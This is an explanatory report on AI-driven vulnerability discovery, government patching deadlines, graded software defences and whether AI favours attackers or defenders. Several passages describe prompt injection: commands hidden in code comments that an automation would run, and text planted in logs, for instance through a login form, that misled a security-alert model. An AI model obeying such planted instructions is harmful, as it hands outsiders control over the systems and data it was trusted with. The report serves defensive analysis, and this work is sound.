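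Attackers can try to misuse this access through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in something the AI will read, such as a document, web page or code comment. Defra advises that nobody can fully fix this weakness, and cites the NCSC's recommendation to limit the damage instead.

In 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the technology department, led a month-long search that used frontier AI models to examine public code from nine government organisations. The Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, at a cost of £13,000 in model use. It does not separate findings in human-written code from those in AI-generated code.

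One flaw was in the automation around a key digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change, and the automation would run them. The attacker could then have stolen the token that the automation used to prove its identity, altered proposed changes and approved further automated steps. The government has fixed all the critical flaws from the search and found no evidence that anyone exploited them.

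The case study doesn't attribute this flaw to AI, and ordinary automation was enough to create it. But a coding agent that reads comments and has a similar token gives outsiders another way into the same repository, and they may be able to instruct it in plain English.

Defra requires human approval before a model's output writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. This suits an assistant that makes occasional suggestions, but an agent may run hundreds of commands on one task, and a developer who has to approve each one will soon stop reading them. It is probably safer to let the agent work on an isolated copy with no real passwords or personal data, and to give it a token that can propose changes but not approve them.

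## Evidence on defences

Most proposed defences are meant to leave fewer flaws in software, repair flaws sooner or limit the damage from a successful attack. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 of them, and only one, writing software in memory-safe languages, received the top grade. They found no test of any of the 15 against an attacker using AI, so the grades describe how well each defence works in general.

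### Fifteen defences and their grades

To earn a strong grade, a defence must have improved the security of software that an organisation runs at scale, for example by reducing the number of vulnerabilities. A second organisation must also have confirmed the effect, or the effect must have lasted several years. A moderate grade requires a measured result on real software, but the result can concern a process, such as how many patches maintainers accepted. Neither grade can rest solely on evidence from a company that sells the defence or the AI model behind it. All other evidence receives a weak grade.

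| Defence | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers could reach | Moderate | Trimming an operating system's core removed 50% to 85% of such code |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft shipped many times more fixes |
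| AI-written patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers accepted 69% of one programme's patches |
| Automatic updates of outside packages | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of proposed security updates, and 3% broke the build |
| Updating by default | Moderate | Silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, and manual ones in 41 |
| Dividing software into compartments | Moderate | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
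| Mathematical proofs written with AI | Weak | Anthropic proved that 239 entry points in 123 code libraries cannot crash, for inputs of limited size |
| Requiring proof with each bug report | Weak | Two bounty programmes require it, with no measured effect |
| Automatic checking of patches | Weak | An AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of fixes in a benchmark |
| Zero trust and least privilege | Weak | Expert advice only |
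| Isolating systems that nobody can patch | Weak | Government advice only |
| Running several independently written versions | Weak | Three AI-written versions gave 43% of the gain expected from truly independent ones |
| AI that detects and responds to intrusions | Weak | Microsoft reports that 80% of its system's detections were right |
| Access controls on AI models | Weak | Developers check identities, with no measured effect on misuse |

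Isolation and least privilege (giving each person and program only the access they need) have weak grades because nobody has measured their effect, so the grades don't mean that these defences fail. This is a serious gap for governments, since an agency with an unpatchable system has few other options. Agencies publish too little about their networks and break-ins for researchers to fill the gap, which would require comparing break-ins at similar agencies with and without isolation.

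The moderate grades also warrant some caution. The Chrome result comes from a change that keeps each website in a separate process, so that a malicious page can't easily read data from another site open in the same browser. Reports fell from nine to two, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Adding such barriers to an existing program takes engineering work on each component, which would be hard in a system that few people still understand.

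The evidence for updating by default covers 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Even with silent updates, half of them stayed unpatched for almost four weeks. Lbath and colleagues also cite a finding that a patch for companies' desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

AI that watches for intruders can miss attacks and can be misled. In one test scenario, a model that sorted security alerts missed at least 40.4% of those that came from an attack. In another experiment, researchers misled a model by planting text in the logs it was reading. An attacker could plant such text by typing an instruction to the model into a login form, because the form's contents often end up in a log.

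### What memory-safe languages achieved

The Android figure is memory errors' share of all vulnerabilities, so it doesn't directly measure how far their number fell. Suppose Android had 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, of which 76 were memory errors. If the number of other flaws stayed at 24, memory errors must have fallen to six for their share to reach 20%. If other flaws became more common, memory errors fell by less. Google measured its own product, but the decline continued for six years, which is long enough to grade the evidence as strong.

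Lbath and colleagues point out that this evidence concerns new code. Programmers who switch to a memory-safe language stop adding memory errors, but errors in the old code remain until someone repairs them or rewrites the code. The Android result therefore supports using such languages for new government systems more than it supports an expensive translation of old ones. A memory-safe language also does not make AI-generated code secure. In Veracode's tests, the models had a high failure rate in Java, which is memory-safe.

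### CISA's new deadlines

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to repair known vulnerabilities. It replaces a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems and the 2021 directive that introduced the list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The 2021 directive gave agencies 14 days to repair a recent flaw on the list and six months for an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

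The new deadlines depend on four criteria, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out:

- People outside the agency can reach the vulnerable system.
- The flaw is on the known-exploited list.
- An attacker can automate every step needed to exploit the flaw.
- Exploiting it gives the attacker total control of the system, not just partial control.

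An official told AFCEA, an American association for military communications specialists, that agencies must patch flaws meeting three or more criteria within three days. Depending on which criteria they meet, other flaws must be patched within 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

In the invented benefits site, outsiders can reach the component and automate an attack on it, but they can get only other people's letters, which counts as partial control. The flaw meets two criteria and gets one of the longer deadlines. If attackers start using it and CISA adds it to the list, the flaw meets three criteria and the deadline becomes three days.

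If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. CISA's guidance tells staff to save the contents of the computer's memory before patching, because this evidence disappears when the machine loses power. They should then finish analysing the evidence and report within 72 hours of the flaw's listing.

### Whether agencies can meet them

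No compliance data exist yet because the deadlines don't take effect until 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. Cloud providers must follow matching rules from the same day, and those that aren't ready by 7 March 2027 will lose their approval.

The closest available figures come from Verizon and cover organisations in general, not federal agencies specifically. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that the share of known-exploited flaws that organisations fully repaired fell from 38% to 26% in 2025. The median repair time rose to 43 days, more than 14 times the shortest deadline in the new CISA directive.

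CISA expects agencies to find time for urgent repairs by postponing minor ones. In its analysis of one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 200,000 unrepaired vulnerabilities across its machines would still have 2,000 to repair within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

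The urgent share may also grow as AI improves, because agents can automate steps that once needed a skilled person. FedRAMP already tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects that the directive rates each flaw without accounting for what else an attacker could reach through it. A flaw that gives only partial control of a minor server can be dangerous if that server holds an administrator's password. BeyondTrust sells software for managing administrator access, but the objection is sound, especially for old systems that share passwords and connections with many others.

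The directive also leaves out most flaws in an agency's own programs, because its criteria apply to vulnerabilities with CVE records. For example, it sets no deadline for fixing a missing permission check in a contractor's custom code, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### How much exposure a deadline prevents

The value of a deadline depends on when attacks begin. In the table below, the patch and the CVE record come out together on day 0, and each cell gives the number of days attackers can exploit the flaw.

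| Attacks begin | Agency patches on day 3 | Agency patches on day 14 | Agency patches on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Day 2 | 1 | 12 | 58 |
| 10 days before the patch | 13 | 24 | 70 |
| At any time, and no patch ever comes | No end | No end | No end |

If attacks begin two days after a patch is released, an agency that installs it on day 3 instead of day 14 avoids 11 of 12 days of exposure. If attacks began ten days before the release, patching on day 3 still avoids 11 days, but 13 remain, ten of them before the patch was available. Such early attacks are common enough to matter, since about a quarter of the flaws on the known-exploited list were on it by the day of their CVE record.

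A real agency may also start later than day 0, because CISA can list a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks. For example, PHP's developers released patches for a set of exploited flaws on 21 October 2026. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October to act. An agency that met the deadline by patching on the last day would still have been exposed for eight days after the patches were released and 12 days after the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaws.

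If a system will never get a patch, the agency can end its exposure only by cutting off attackers' route to it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch or attacks that begin before a flaw is on the list. The alert calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies that have severe difficulty installing a patch are supposed to contact CISA.

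The directive gives agencies some reason to disconnect vulnerable systems, because doing so can extend the deadline. If an agency takes a system off the internet, a flaw that met three of the four criteria now meets two and gets a longer deadline. A flaw that met all four still meets three, so the agency still has only three days.

Waiting for the next upgrade to fix a flaw is risky in legacy systems, because the upgrade may be years away or not scheduled at all. For example, GAO found no modernisation plan for the Energy Department's 25-year-old system. A flaw that seems minor today could stay in such a system indefinitely, and an AI agent could later combine it with others into a usable attack.

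Disconnecting a system immediately protects it from outsiders, but may also stop a service that people depend on. A less drastic option is a gateway that passes on only the few kinds of request the system needs. This reduces what an attacker can try, although a malicious request may still look legitimate.

### Repairs written by AI

By October 2025, Google's repair agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. That is few compared with the thousands of flaws agents now report, but it showed that maintainers would accept AI-written patches. Lbath and colleagues give such patches a moderate grade only if a person reviews them, because in a benchmark, a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities.

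PortGPT, an open-source agent, takes a fix for the current version of a program and adapts it to an older version. This is called backporting, and it is particularly useful for old systems. Maintainers of the Linux kernel accepted all the backports that PortGPT's developers submitted. The agency in the invented example needs the same kind of repair because it is stuck on a 2012 version of the component. But the Linux project had experts who could review the backports, and a version that its maintainers abandoned years ago may have neither reviewers nor tests.

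Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits, but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Including a patch may make a report easier to act on, or the programme may have written patches for the flaws that were easier to fix. Lbath and colleagues advise anyone who reports flaws found with AI to confirm them first and include a proposed fix.

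OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, has the best published success rate. Partners undid only 0.53% of its fixes. However, organisations usually undo a fix because it breaks something they notice. A fix that leaves part of the vulnerability in place may not disrupt the program, so nobody would undo it. The figure comes from OpenAI itself and covers only fixes that passed the service's own checks.

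An agency that can't send its code to an outside company may be able to use an open-weight model. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers have connected models from the same cheap Flash family to ARTEX, so defenders who keep their code in-house don't necessarily have weaker tools than their attackers.

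The NCSC argues that defenders cannot use agents as freely as attackers can, because a faulty change can stop a public service. At the Defense Factory's rate, an agency that installed 1,000 AI-written fixes would have to undo about five. If one of those five stopped benefit payments, testing it for another week might have been the better choice. An attacker whose agent makes a similar mistake may lose only a few dollars and a chance to break in.

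The NCSC's argument applies mainly to changes on live systems. Agents can search for flaws, write patches and test them on a copy of the system without putting the service at risk, while a person decides when to install them. The copy must be realistic enough to show what a patch would break, and many old systems have no such copy. Building one may therefore speed up an agency's patching more than buying a better model would.

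### Advice from the NCSC and GAO

In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades. Computer Weekly quotes it as expecting a "forced correction" of technical debt in all types of software, from open source to online services. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale*, the NCSC recommends patching internet-facing systems first, then internal infrastructure and critical security equipment. It also encourages automatic updates and hot patching, which repairs a program while it runs.

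Britain's advice ranks systems mainly by where they are on the network, while CISA's directive also ranks the flaws themselves. The British approach is easier to follow when hundreds of patches arrive at once, because staff can set the order in advance. But it may lead them to fix harmless flaws in public websites before a dangerous one on an internal server.

According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber security team, the NCSC also advises organisations to reduce the number of systems that attackers can reach, and warns that patching alone may not be enough for legacy systems. Moderate evidence supports removing code that attackers can reach. The case for isolating whatever remains rests only on reasoned judgement, but waiting for better evidence would leave unpatchable systems exposed.

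In November 2026 GAO published 16 policy options for the use of AI in cyber security. Legislators, agencies and companies can choose among them, and GAO does not expect anyone to adopt them all. Some options address long-standing problems, such as conflicting security requirements, poor sharing of threat information and neglect of basic practices. Others would fund research and test environments or train staff, including in the skills they would need if the AI tools stopped working.

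Agencies that use defensive AI could require a person to authorise any action with serious consequences, check the tools' output before and during use, and keep a predictable fallback, such as a rule-based program or a manual procedure. GAO also suggests restricting autonomous AI in consequential roles until someone has certified it.

These controls would reduce the risk that the NCSC describes, but human approval takes time. If an AI tool detects an intruder at 2 a.m., it might have to wait until 9 a.m. for permission to disconnect the affected machine. Some intruders using ARTEX have gained privileged access in under three hours, so by morning this one could control much more than a single machine. An agency could reasonably let the tool disconnect an ordinary office computer without approval, because staff can reconnect it within minutes, but require approval before the tool acts on the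 payments system. The agency would have to decide before an attack which systems require approval.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time, while others think AI is finding flaws faster than people can fix them. Evidence supports both views. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft shipped far more fixes after scanning their own code, but outside maintainers have not fixed most of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Lbath and colleagues infer that AI-led searching helps most when the people doing it can also fix what they find.

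Defenders have the advantage in browsers because the company that finds a flaw also controls the code, can test a fix on many kinds of machine and can send it to users automatically. Agencies benefit when they use such products and leave automatic updates on.

An agency's advantage over attackers in securing its custom software is access to the code, but this helps only if the agency searches the code for vulnerabilities and has someone who can fix them. The British government's search of its own public code cost only £13,000 in model use, so the constraint for many agencies will be staff rather than money for AI.

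Attackers have the advantage when a product no longer gets patches. AI can help the owner find flaws and write rules that block known attacks, but the flaws remain, and an attacker can keep looking for a request that the rules don't cover. The same is true while an agency delays installing an available patch.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore varies between a government's systems. In the same department, it may favour the defender on staff laptops and the attacker on a server that nobody has updated since 2012. An agency can also shift the balance towards the defender on a particular system by making that system easier to patch.

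### Whether restricting models buys useful time

In the spring of 2026, AI companies gave software makers access to their most capable models before the public and potential attackers could use them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The length of this head start depended on how soon comparable open-weight models appeared, and most estimates put that at about four to eight months.

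Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative sample took a median of 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw, and large organisations usually need another 30 to 60 days to install a patch. Together these figures suggest four to six months from report to installation, though this is a rough estimate because they come from different groups. If defenders had a four-month head start, the patch for even a flaw found on the first day might reach government machines too late. Eight months would leave time to deal with flaws found in roughly the first two to four months.

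Organisations that patch faster benefit more from the same delay. Chrome's developers typically fix bugs reported with AI help in under four weeks and distribute updates automatically, so four months gives them time for several rounds of searching for bugs and fixing them. Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to start with their most exposed code. They conclude that restricting models delays the spread of these abilities by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have them.

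Restrictions also hinder defenders. While only selected partners can use the best model, an agency outside the group can't use it to examine its own code, which may be the part of its software that no vendor will ever check. And keeping the strongest models private does little to stop attackers who get in with leaked passwords, old flaws and cheap open-weight models, as many did in the autumn of 2026.

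The delay still helps if somebody uses it to repair software. An agency can do so by installing the partners' patches as they appear, and by asking for access to the restricted models or asking a partner to search its custom code. If the agency does neither, its systems will be just as exposed when the open-weight models catch up.
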